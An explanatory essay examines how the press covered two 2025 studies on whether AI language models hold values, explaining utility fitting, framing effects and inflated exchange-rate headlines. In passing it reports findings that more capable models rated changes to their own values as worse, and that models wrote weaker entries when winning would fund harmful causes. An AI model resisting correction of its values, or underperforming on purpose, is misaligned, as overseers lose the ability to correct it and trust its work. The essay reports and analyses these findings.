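# How press coverage shapes public understanding of research on whether AI models have values

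## The dispute and how a research paper becomes news

A large language model (LLM), or "model" for short, is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. In early 2025, two groups of researchers published studies that bear on whether these systems have values. The CAIS paper, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), came out in February. Its authors, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, reported that models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent ranking, and that the fit gets better as models grow. They concluded that models have emergent values, meaning consistent preferences that a model acquires in training without its developers specifying them. The MIT paper, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), followed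 in March. It reported that the preferences a model expresses can shift when only the format of the question changes.

The two papers overlap less than the later argument about them might suggest. Khan and colleagues wrote mainly about cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match the views common in a given culture, and discussed the CAIS paper as one case study near the end. Press coverage presented their work as settling whether AI models have values. According to MIT News, the university's news office, the technology site TechCrunch reported that MIT researchers had concluded that AI does not develop "value systems" over time. Whether that describes the study fairly depends a good deal on what "having values" means, and deciding that requires some idea of where a model's answers come from.

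### What a model is and how training shapes its answers

A model consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. Given some text, the program calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps to write an answer. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers, which is why researchers ask it many times.

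The model's numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and changes all the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes in an opinion about, say, capital punishment at this stage, but the text is full of opinions, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce them in some mixture. A researcher who compared nine LLMs said in the Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots*, "We're getting the values that were embedded in the potential data."

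Developers then train the model further, in a stage called fine-tuning. In the most familiar method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Khan and colleagues point out that this rewards whatever the raters approve of, which doesn't guarantee that a model asked to speak for a group of people will represent them accurately. Companies also choose a character for their product. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described how its staff "decide on a set of preferred behaviors" and then train the model towards them, in a passage quoted in Big Medium's *What are the “values” of AI?* OpenAI worked partly through written instructions. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, from January 2023 each chat began with hidden text identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the resulting character denied having beliefs or subjective experiences.

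A chatbot's statement that it has no values is as much a product of its training and instructions as a statement that it has some, so neither can settle whether it does. Researchers therefore look for patterns across thousands of answers instead of asking the model outright. The word "emergent" is also hard to apply, because a model's leaning may come from the text it was first trained on, the raters, the character its makers chose, or the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that the text is the source, because larger models from different companies produce similar rankings and those companies train on overlapping data.

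A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by its content. People show framing effects too, and survey researchers have long known that the number of answer options on a form can change the results.

### Three things "the model has values" can mean

Suppose a supermarket gives a customer a questionnaire listing a hundred pairs of foods, and he ticks the one he would rather have in each pair. He ticks apples over crisps, wholemeal bread over white and lentils over sausages, and he never contradicts himself. The manager can then rank all the foods in a single list and use it to predict how the customer will answer a pair he has not yet seen.

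The questionnaire showed that the shopper's answers form a consistent pattern, but somebody has to look in his trolley to find out what he buys, because people who tick lentils sometimes buy sausages. Even a trolley full of lentils would not show that he cares about his health. He may be shopping from a list his daughter wrote, or he may have noticed the manager watching.

A claim that a model has values can mean that its answers form a consistent pattern, that its actions follow that pattern, or that it cares about something. A study can give good evidence that the answers are consistent without settling whether the model acts accordingly or cares about anything.

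Mazeika and colleagues say that their primary method in the CAIS paper is to ask models for stated preferences, using a forced choice in which the model must answer "A" or "B" and cannot say "neither" or "equal". If the answers cover every pair and contain no loops (apples over crisps, crisps over bread, bread over apples), a utility function can represent them by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. In the peer-reviewed version, they write that models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense", which roughly means that their preferences can be represented this way. In that literature, "the model prefers x to y" means that it picks x more often than y. They add in an appendix that utilities are "necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value", because absolute prohibitions, for example, translate badly into numbers.

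Other researchers use an even broader definition of "value". In *Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study of real conversations with Claude, Huang, Durmus and colleagues count any normative consideration "stated or demonstrated in model responses" as a value. They found 3,307 of them. Under this definition, a value need not persist from one conversation to the next.

There is less evidence about what models do than about what they say they would do. The CAIS researchers did compare their rankings with free-form replies, asking, for instance, which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. Such replies go beyond choosing "A" or "B", but the model is still only saying what it would do. *HarvestBench*, a preprint of September 2026, comes closer to testing actions. It places models in a game as agents that make moves instead of giving opinions, and measures whether they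 will accept a loss to avoid killing animals. Some models ran animals over even when they had nothing to lose by sparing them, though models may behave differently outside a game, where the stakes are real.

A questionnaire can't show whether a model cares, and a game probably can't either. Writers who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous make a version of this point. On the website If Anyone Builds It, the page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* distinguishes having a concept of goodness from being "animated by that goodness concept". A model can tell good deeds from bad ones very reliably, as a theologian or a con man can, but that ability alone doesn't show what motivates it.

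The MIT result bears most directly on whether a model's answers are consistent. If the answers change when a survey adds a "no preference" option, then the survey's format produced some of the original pattern. That is a serious objection to reading the answers as fixed preferences. But the result doesn't establish how the model acts outside the survey, and still less whether it cares about anything. A headline announcing that AI has values, or that it has none, treats these separate questions as one.

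### From preprint to reader

Both papers first appeared as preprints, which are papers posted publicly by their authors before peer review. In peer review, other specialists read and criticise a study, then advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. Most computer science preprints go to arXiv, a free public repository. Its hundreds of volunteer moderators check whether a submission fits its subject area and might interest professional researchers, but not whether the results are right. These are "quick checks", according to the repository's page *Volunteer Moderators*, and if a moderator sees no problem, the paper is posted without further action. Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, notes that arXiv later tightened its rules, asking from 31 October 2025 for proof of prior peer review for computer science surveys and position papers.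 Both papers discussed here report new experiments, so they fall outside that rule.

Both studies were eventually peer reviewed, but reporters who covered them in the spring of 2025 did so before that process was complete. The MIT paper appeared at a conference in June 2025, about three months after the preprint, and the CAIS paper appeared at another in December, about ten months after its preprint. Earlier review would not necessarily have led to cautious headlines. The conference version of the CAIS paper adds a comparison with purely random answers to a passage that lacked one in the preprint, which is a real improvement, but its abstract still ends with the claim that value systems "have already emerged in AIs".

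Authors are usually the first to tell the public about their paper. They post a thread on social media with a chart or two, and their organisation may send out a newsletter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did so on 18 February 2025 with *AI Safety Newsletter #48*. CAIS tells the newsletter's readers that they need no technical background, and in this issue it contrasted the paper with the common view of models as "fundamentally passive tools". Only the people who write and publish these announcements have to approve them, yet many reporters read them before the paper, and sometimes instead of it.

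Next, a university press office can issue a press release, which the researchers have normally read and approved. Their review helps catch errors but does little to restrain enthusiasm, since the office and the researchers both gain from attention. The office can also publicize the work after the press has covered it. MIT News, for example, keeps a list called "In the Media", where each entry names an outlet and summarizes its story in a sentence or two, typically with a quotation from someone at MIT. Its entries on the TechCrunch report and on a Guardian story about AI systems that deceive both take this form. A reader who finds the claim there sees MIT named as both the researchers' university and the publisher, though the entry summarizes a reporter's account of the work.

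To write the news story, a careful reporter reads the paper, speaks to an author and looks for a specialist who had no part in the study. An editor then reads the draft. Few daily newsrooms have a separate fact-checker for an article of this size, and many do not let researchers see the text before it runs. Some stories start with a person rather than a paper. The Washington Times (2025) based its article of 21 March on an interview with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS and a co-author of the CAIS paper. Much of the article concerned deterrence and China.

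Reporters often do not write their own headlines. At most news organisations an editor writes the headline or has the final say on it, taking into account space and what readers will click. An article may also have more than one headline. On 2 October 2026 the Russian tabloid Life.ru covered a preprint by Edoardo Bolzoni and Valerio Capraro, who had presented ten models with dilemmas. The heading of its article, *Её жизнь дороже?* (2026) ("Is Her Life Worth More?"), went on to say that GPT had agreed to save the world at a man's expense but had stood up for a woman. The browser title said that GPT had agreed to sacrifice a man but not a woman. Neither title mentions a study, but the summary attached to the link does, and it calls the work a preprint. "Agreed" and "stood up for" are anthropomorphic, meaning that they describe a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings.

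After publication, other sites rewrite or repost the story, people share the headline alone, and forums discuss it. If the original outlet corrects an error, the copies usually don't change. On forums, anyone can challenge a claim, and readers of these two papers could also check the results themselves because both groups put their code and data online. This openness also makes it possible for a finding to resurface long after the first coverage. In October 2025 a pseudonymous writer, Arctotherium (2025), applied a method much like that of the CAIS paper to newer models. The online magazine Pirate Wires republished the results for readers who may never have heard of the original paper or the objections to it.

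### Timeline

- February 2025: Mazeika and colleagues post the CAIS paper on arXiv.
- 18 February 2025: The Center for AI Safety presents the paper in its newsletter.
- March 2025: Khan and colleagues post the MIT paper on arXiv.
- 21 March 2025: The Washington Times publishes its interview-based story on Hendrycks and superintelligent AI.
- April 2025: TechCrunch publishes the report on the MIT paper that MIT News lists.
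- 23 June 2025: Khan and colleagues publish the peer-reviewed MIT paper at the FAccT conference in Athens.
- 24 October 2025: Pirate Wires republishes the tests by Arctotherium of how newer models rank human lives.
- 31 October 2025: arXiv begins to require proof of peer review for computer science surveys and position papers, as Singh notes.
- 19 November 2025: Pirate Wires publishes a follow-up by Arctotherium on political affiliation.
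- 3 December 2025: Pirate Wires publishes a further follow-up by Arctotherium on sexual orientation and gender identity.
- December 2025: The NeurIPS conference features the peer-reviewed CAIS paper, *Utility Engineering*.
- September 2026: *HarvestBench*, a test of models' conduct towards animals in a game, appears on arXiv.
- 2 October 2026: Life.ru covers the preprint by Bolzoni and Capraro.
- 15 November 2026: Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, reports an exploratory test of models' preferences about the long-term future.

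## What the two studies did and what each one shows

The CAIS and MIT researchers both gave models questions with a fixed set of answers. The questions and answer options differed, but the groups differed more in how they treated inconsistency in the models' responses. The CAIS group averaged it out to see what was left, while the MIT group measured it.

### Turning answers into a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some are enormous (an asteroid devastates the Earth), and a few concern AI itself, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two of these outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with a single letter.

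The researchers asked the model each question 20 times. Half of the time they swapped the two options, because some models favor the letter A or the letter B regardless of which option it labels. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for it.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and asking 23 models about each pair 20 times would have cost a great deal, so the researchers used 8,965 pairs. They began with random pairs and worked out a provisional ranking. After that, they mostly picked new pairs from outcomes that were close together in the ranking and had not yet come up often. They recalculated the ranking after each batch of about 500 pairs. They also left some randomly chosen pairs out of the calculation so that they could test the result on them.

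The calculation uses a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It gives every outcome x an average utility, μx, and a variance, σx², which measures how much that utility wobbles from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a function that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%. If two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, then the difference divided by the square root of the summed variances is 1. The chance of choosing the outcome with the higher average utility is therefore Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance were 2, the chance would be only about 69%.

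A computer adjusts 1,000 numbers (an average and a variance for each outcome) until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible. This produces a ranking from any set of answers, even nonsensical ones, so the important test is whether the ranking predicts the pairs that the researchers set aside.

### How well the ranking fits

For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the ranking correctly predicted the favoured outcome in 92.0% of those pairs. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" by coin toss, and the ranking was right in 50.3% of pairs. They also measured confidence, which is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over all pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3% and the coin 58.7%. The coin's score is above 50% because 20 tosses seldom split evenly, and the more common side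 takes about 59% of them on average. Loops like the one with apples, crisps and bread were also much rarer for GPT-4o. The paper's chart, which uses a logarithmic scale, shows them in about 2.5% of sampled triples for GPT-4o and about 33% for the coin.

So GPT-4o's answers are not random, but a coin flip is a weak baseline. The CAIS researchers' diagram of the "existing view" they mean to overturn lists three beliefs: that AI preferences are random and meaningless, that biased training data shape what models write, and that AIs are passive tools. Doing better than a coin flip is evidence against only the first. A model that had merely absorbed how people talk about asteroids and kayaks would also rank them consistently. Many of the test pairs must also have been easy, because two outcomes picked at random from a list ranging from coffee mugs to global devastation will often be far apart.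 It would have been more informative to test how well another ranking, such as an average person's, predicted GPT-4o's choices, because that would have shown how much of the 92% was specific to the model.

The claim that values emerge as models grow rests on a comparison of 23 models of varying ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, correlate strongly with the accuracy of the fitted ranking (0.756), with confidence (0.873) and with how rarely loops occur (−0.787 for lo
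op frequency). The researchers describe this as a trend of "scale", but their charts plot exam scores, which correspond only roughly to model size. A model that does badly in the exam may also misread the question, which would make its choices look incoherent whatever preferences it had, so part of the trend could reflect better reading comprehension. Most of the models also belong to just two families, Llama (from Meta) and Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba), so the comparison provides fewer than 23 independent pieces of evidence.

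Further tests support the same conclusion. In one, the researchers offered gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether a model's utility for the gamble equalled the average utility of its possible results. The discrepancy was smaller in models with higher exam scores (a correlation of −0.874). In another, they trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to read an outcome's utility from the numbers inside the model while it processed the text. The detector did little better than chance with a small Llama model, but came close to the full method with a large one. This is good evidence that the ranking corresponds to something in the model's internal workings, but it doesn't establish what that something is, since an internal measure of how nice or nasty an event sounds would probably pass the test too. On the free-form questions, such as those about saving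 paintings, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

The researchers then used the rankings to look for particular preferences. With 150 proposals for American policy, they found that most models have similar political preferences. They also described futures in which a model's own preference between two outcomes flips, and found that more capable models rated the larger flips worse. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that this does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. In another experiment, they showed that a fairly short course of training can alter a model's preferences. They had a Llama model play six citizens for each question in a simulated assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and then trained a smaller Llama model on the votes. After two passes through about 10,000 questions, the smaller model's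 agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### How a modest preference becomes ten to one

The most quotable results in the CAIS paper are exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a model's fitted utilities treat as equal to one unit of another. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The researchers first fitted the utilities and then calculated these rates from them; no model ever stated such a figure.

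For this part of the study the outcomes are quantities, such as a given number of lives in a given country. The researchers find the utility of each quantity as before, and then draw a curve through the results for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, b sets the height of the curve, and a sets its steepness. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of utility, about 2.3 times a. To get an exchange rate, one finds how many lives in the first country have the same utility as a given number in the second. If both curves have the same steepness and their heights differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where e is about 2.718.

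Suppose there are two countries, Northland and Southland, and that saving one Northlander has a utility 1 higher than saving one Southlander. If all variances are 0.5, a model choosing between one Northlander and one Southlander picks the Northlander 84% of the time, whatever the value of a. But the number of Southlanders that equals one Northlander does depend on a. It is e^1, or about 2.7, if a is 1, and e^(1/0.434), or about 10, if a is 0.434.

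| Steepness (a) | Utility added by saving ten times as many people | Chance of choosing ten people over one from the same country | Southlanders equal to one Northlander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 99% | 2.7 |
| 0.434 | 1.00 | 84% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 68% | 148 |

The third column shows why this happens. Where the curve is flat, the model barely responds to the number of people saved. When a is 0.434, it would choose to save ten Southlanders over one Southlander only 84% of the time, which is a strange failing but has nothing to do with nationality. It therefore takes an enormous number of extra Southlanders to offset a modest preference between countries. Someone who hears "ten American lives for one Japanese life" will picture a powerful bias against Americans, but the same ratio could come from a moderate bias in a model that barely responds to the number of lives. We can't tell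 which is the case from the ratio alone.

In the first version of the CAIS paper, a chart shows how GPT-4o values the wellbeing of various individuals, measured in years of healthy life. Mazeika and colleagues labelled one bar 6.4 × 10²¹, which is about ten billion times the combined lifespans of everyone now alive. It is hard to see what holding such an extreme preference would mean, but an exponential function can easily produce the number from a nearly flat line. The chart in the conference version has no such label, and in that version the researchers leave out any person or group whose utilities are too far from the fitted curve. This is a sensible precaution against bad fits, but it doesn't address flatness, because a flat curve can fit flat data perfectly.

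Another difficulty arises when the two curves differ in steepness. If Northland's curve is 0.5 ln N + 1 and Southland's is ln N, one Northlander equals 2.7 Southlanders, but 100 Northlanders equal only about 27. The model seems to favour Northland when few lives are at stake and Southland when many are. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate, and in some analyses average the rates over several models or goods. Such a single figure may be misleading when the curves cross, though it may be a fair summary when they run parallel.

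Even so, GPT-4o chose some countries' citizens over others often enough to produce a pattern, so the order of the countries is better supported than the size of the ratios. The CAIS researchers observe that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright. They think the denial is superficial and that their method measures the preferences beneath it. Khan and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

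### What the MIT researchers tested

Researchers often give models opinion surveys written for people and conclude from the answers that a model is, say, closer to Americans than to Indonesians. In the MIT paper, Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind this practice on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They minimized the randomness in the models' answers and ran every question three times, so chance can't explain much of what they found.

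They called the first assumption stability, meaning that a model's cultural leaning should stay the same when a survey changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. They took 180 questions, such as how important religion is in your life, that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the list of options, so that it started with "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In others they asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts these changes caused with the variation between countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. The shifts were often larger than this, and reversing the options alone could move a model's answers further than the typical gap between two countries.

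A second stability test dealt with hiring. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, producing 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Khan and colleagues varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, what role the model played, and whether it had to give reasons first. In 13 of the 24 combinations of change and cultural dimension, the ratings moved by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, and in ten they did not move significantly. Asking for reasons had a very large effect on ratings of letters that differed in long-term orientation (0.770) and almost none on ratings of those that differed in attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

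The ratings were unstable in some respects and steady in others, and some of the changes to the prompt were less trivial than others. A model that has to write two or three sentences of reasons has more to go on when it reaches its rating, so a rating that differs from its snap judgement isn't obviously a defect. That reasoning doesn't justify a rating that changes because the list of options was reversed.

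Extrapolability, the second assumption, means that agreement with a culture on a few matters predicts agreement on the rest. The models answered a 24-question survey as if they were people from 65 countries, with 13 countries assigned to each model. The researchers grouped the countries using all six cultural dimensions, grouped them again using fewer, and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. The score stayed near chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them. Real people's answers showed the same pattern. This is a good reason not to describe a culture or a model by a handful of questions, but it gives no reason to think that models are less coherent than people. If anything, the models' groupings were slightly more consistent.

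The third assumption, steerability, is that a model can reliably take on a particular culture's outlook when a prompt tells it to. The models did very badly at this. Using instructions from earlier research, Khan and colleagues found that the distance between a model's answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. Automatically optimised instructions reduced this to 1.94 times, which still means that, on average, people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from that country. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace opinion polls with chatbots, but it has little bearing on emergent values, since having firm values of its own might be what makes a model bad at adopting others.

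Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) have since found the same weakness in surveys. In *Break the Checkbox*, they report that reordering the choices leads to inconsistent answers, and that models showed stronger cultural alignment when they weren't forced to pick from a list. An unstable survey result may therefore suggest a leaning where there is none, or hide a steadier one that shows up in free text.

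### One life against one life

Near the end of the MIT paper, Khan and colleagues examined the CAIS result on human lives, which they suspected depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another. They covered every pair of the 11 countries in the CAIS chart, three times in each order, for a total of 330 answers. The model answered on a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. The researchers then repeated the questions on a four-point scale without the middle option.

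GPT-4o's answers show that the format of a question can decide its result. On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the CAIS paper. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

It is less clear what the demonstration proves. Khan and colleagues say in a footnote that they quantified preferences differently from Mazeika and colleagues at CAIS. They averaged ratings, whereas the CAIS group derived exchange rates from logarithmic curves. The MIT questions also only compared one life with one life. An exchange rate of ten to one implies that a model would rather save one Japanese person than five Americans. The MIT researchers could have tested this ratio by keeping the neutral option and varying the numbers. If GPT-4o had then chosen the five Americans, the claimed rate would have been wrong for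 that format.

There is also the matter of which answer to believe. Khan and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a mere habit of choosing the first option would have cancelled out on the four-point scale and left all the countries equal. They were not equal. Something in GPT-4o tipped its answers towards certain countries once it had to choose. The neutral answer, for its part, may be just as much a product of circumstances, because developers train models to give replies that people approve of, and few people would approve of ranking nationalities. A mother may say that she has no favourite among her children and still always ring the same one first. Her phone bill doesn't prove that she is lying, but it would be odd to throw it away. (With GPT-4o we don't even have a phone bill, only a second questionnaire.)

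Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs are largely constructed to suit the way a question is asked, and they warn against mistaking features of a test for features of the model. The warning seems right, but a study of one model and 11 countries can't support so broad a conclusion about what models are like. They are aware of the danger of going too far, and write of evaluations of cultural alignment that their work "should not be understood as showing that they are fundamentally invalid".

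Later work suggests that the lack of a neutral option also matters for models other than GPT-4o. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. A forced choice would have made all of these look like preferences.

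But the same experiment also gives some support to the other side. Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers, ranked the values by the remaining ones, and compared this ranking with the values the models favoured when forced to choose an action in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For many models, the match was much closer than when both rankings came from forced choices. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. These models seem to have some definite preferences, but forced choices mix them with many answers given out of indifference. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive answers remained.

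### The CAIS defence

Mazeika and colleagues make their own argument about indifference, though they did not write it in answer to the MIT paper. The version they posted on 19 February 2025, before the MIT paper came out, already refers readers to an appendix on the order of the options. The conference version does not cite Khan and colleagues.

Even leading models sometimes choose the same letter when the order of two options is swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. It therefore defaulted to "A" only when the options were close in value. Averaging over the two orders turns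 those "A" answers into an even split, which the utility calculation treats as a tie.

The car example persuasively answers a crude version of the objection, that a model that always says "A" can't have preferences at all. The researchers add that averaging over both orders makes the rankings much more accurate for a wide range of models. They take this as strong evidence that models choose the same letter as a learned strategy for signalling neutrality. They claim too much, because averaging would also improve the rankings if the letter were a meaningless reflex that appeared whenever nothing stronger overrode it. Utilities are calculated the same way under either explanation, so the simpler one is enough for that purpose.

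More importantly, the argument doesn't explain away the MIT result. A forced choice can record a tie, as the argument holds, but only if the model splits its answers evenly between the outcomes. GPT-4o did not do so with the 11 countries. Its answers leaned one way on the four-point scale, even after averaging over both orders, but it chose the neutral option on the five-point scale. If it leaned only because it had to choose, then swapping the order of the options doesn't remove that effect.

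The conference version of the CAIS paper also reports robustness tests. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They rephrased the question and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. Finally, they placed the questions after long stretches of software code to see whether the preferences would drift during unrelated work. In every case the utilities correlated strongly with the original ones, whereas random rankings did not.

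These results deserve some weight, because if GPT-4o ranks outcomes in much the same way in Arabic as in English, its ranking can't depend on a quirk of English phrasing. However, the researchers tested only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and they used mild rephrasings such as "Which option do you prefer?" Forum users who reworded the question more thoroughly got smaller differences between countries. Every test also made the model choose one of two outcomes, with no neutral option, so the results don't address the MIT researchers' main suspicion.

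The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still uses this format in its *AI Values Dashboard*, a 2026 website that ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. If its choice flips when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie. This detects indifference like that in the car example, but it would miss a model that would have said "neither" but picks the same country both times when made to choose.

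### Where the papers conflict

The two studies directly conflict only over how to explain GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives. Mazeika and colleagues describe it as a deeply ingrained bias, while Khan and colleagues attribute it largely to the way the question was put. On present evidence, neither description is quite right. GPT-4o shows a leaning when it must choose, but not when it may decline. "Ingrained" suggests a bias that would appear in many settings, and Mazeika and colleagues don't establish that for national origin. But calling the leaning an artefact doesn't explain why it favours particular countries.

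The papers also seem to disagree about stability in general, but they can both be correct because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues changed labels and punctuation and found that the ranking barely changed, whereas Khan and colleagues reversed a list of options and found that answers shifted by more than the differences between nations. Mazeika and colleagues used a correlation, which compares the pattern of two sets of scores and is unaffected by a shift that applies to all of them equally. If reversing the options raised every answer by 0.2, the correlation would still be perfect, but the measure Khan and colleagues used would show the full 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders before they calculated anything, which removed the effect that Khan and colleagues were looking for. Even when the correlation is high across outcomes as far apart as asteroids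 and kayaks, outcomes ranked close together can change places considerably, and saving a German and saving an Italian are presumably ranked close together.

The MIT paper has no evidence for or against the CAIS paper's central claim, that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Khan and colleagues tested five models, all leading systems of their time, with no small models for comparison. They also did not repeat the test with 500 outcomes or check for loops. Any argument that their paper refutes emergent values would have to rest on its results from opinion surveys, cover letters and 11 countries.

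The coherence itself has held up in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the CAIS method on seven of them, with separate rankings for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

They then tested whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, which neither of the 2025 papers had done. They had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing what had been promised. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do its best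 produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the judges could evidently recognise extra effort. When winning would have funded something harmful, however, the models wrote worse, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices on a questionnaire should not count as evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere.

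## How claims grew between the data and the headline

Reporters are not always responsible when a headline claims more than a study has shown, though people tend to blame them. They added little to the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the CAIS researchers had already put it in a caption. The claim that AI has no value systems, however, goes well beyond anything in the MIT paper, and it grew mostly after the researchers had finished writing.

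### Ten Americans for one Japanese

In the CAIS experiment on human lives, each option described a number of patients from a particular country being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers presented the options to GPT-4o as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state it would prefer. GPT-4o was therefore comparing two good outcomes. Nobody told it that the patients in option B would die if it chose option A, although that is what the phrase "trading lives" suggests.

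The difference matters because the value of a piece of news depends on what one already expects. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations of their conference version that a model may assign little utility to news of a cancer cure if it believes one already exists. They found little distortion of this kind in practice. Still, a model might expect American patients to get good treatment anyway, and so assign less utility to news of their rescue than to news of a rescue in Nigeria, without valuing their lives less. This can't be the whole explanation, since Japan also has excellent hospitals and its patients still ranked above American ones.

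The answers support the fairly modest claim that GPT-4o, when it must pick one of two such pieces of news, tends to favour patients from some countries over others, with Nigeria first among the 11 in the chart and the United States last. The ratio of ten to one comes from the curve fitted to these answers, and it may reflect GPT-4o's weak response to numbers as much as any leaning against Americans.

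In the caption, Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for a single Japanese one. Economists routinely say that a shopper is willing to trade two apples for a pear if she would be equally content with either, whether or not she ever makes the trade. A reader without that training is more likely to imagine a machine that would let ten Americans die. The caption ends with the qualification that the rates are "implicit in the preference structure" and only become evident through large-scale analysis, but a suspicious reader could easily take this to mean that the researchers had uncovered a secret.

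Other parts of the first version are even less precise. In an overview, the researchers write that LLMs in general "value the lives of humans unequally", and they give the example of two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. The chart covers only GPT-4o and includes neither country. A later diagram gives "1 U.S. Life = 5 Norway Lives" as an example of an undesirable value to correct. Together, the two examples would make one American worth two and a half Tanzanians, but the chart ranks Americans last. Perhaps the examples come from different models or are only illustrations, but readers can't tell. The conference version omits the overview but keeps the diagram.

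The abstract refers to "problematic and often shocking values". "Shocking" describes a reaction, not a measurement, and its position matters because many reporters and readers read only the abstract. The abstract doesn't mention nationality, so anyone who repeated the ten-to-one figure had either opened the paper or seen someone else's account of it.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the paper's findings about lives more cautiously than the researchers had in their caption. It said that "some models assigned higher utility to individuals in certain countries", without giving a ratio or mentioning trades between lives. But it was bolder in telling readers that AI systems have worldviews "that influence their decision-making", since the only evidence for this was written answers. It also presented the findings as a challenge to the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases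 in its training data. In the paper, Mazeika and colleagues suspect that training data produce the preferences that models share. They concede that one could call this "training data bias", which the newsletter doesn't mention, but argue that the preferences have too much structure for that label to explain them fully.

One claim grew because the word "simulated" was left out. In the abstract, the researchers write that they reduced political bias by aligning a model with "a citizen assembly", which the newsletter defines as "a representative group of individuals". A model played the citizens, and no people took part.

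The CAIS chart concerned nationality, but *Are AI models racist?*, an undated article on Statement, a news site connected with the Slovak daily Štandard, presented the finding as one about race. The article's figures for black and white people come from Arctotherium's later tests of newer models, but the sentence below the headline credits them to "the researchers who made this shocking discovery". The word "shocking" comes from the original paper's abstract. Pictures carry Arctotherium's name from early in the article, but the text doesn't explain who ran the later tests until a passage about the Grok model near the end.

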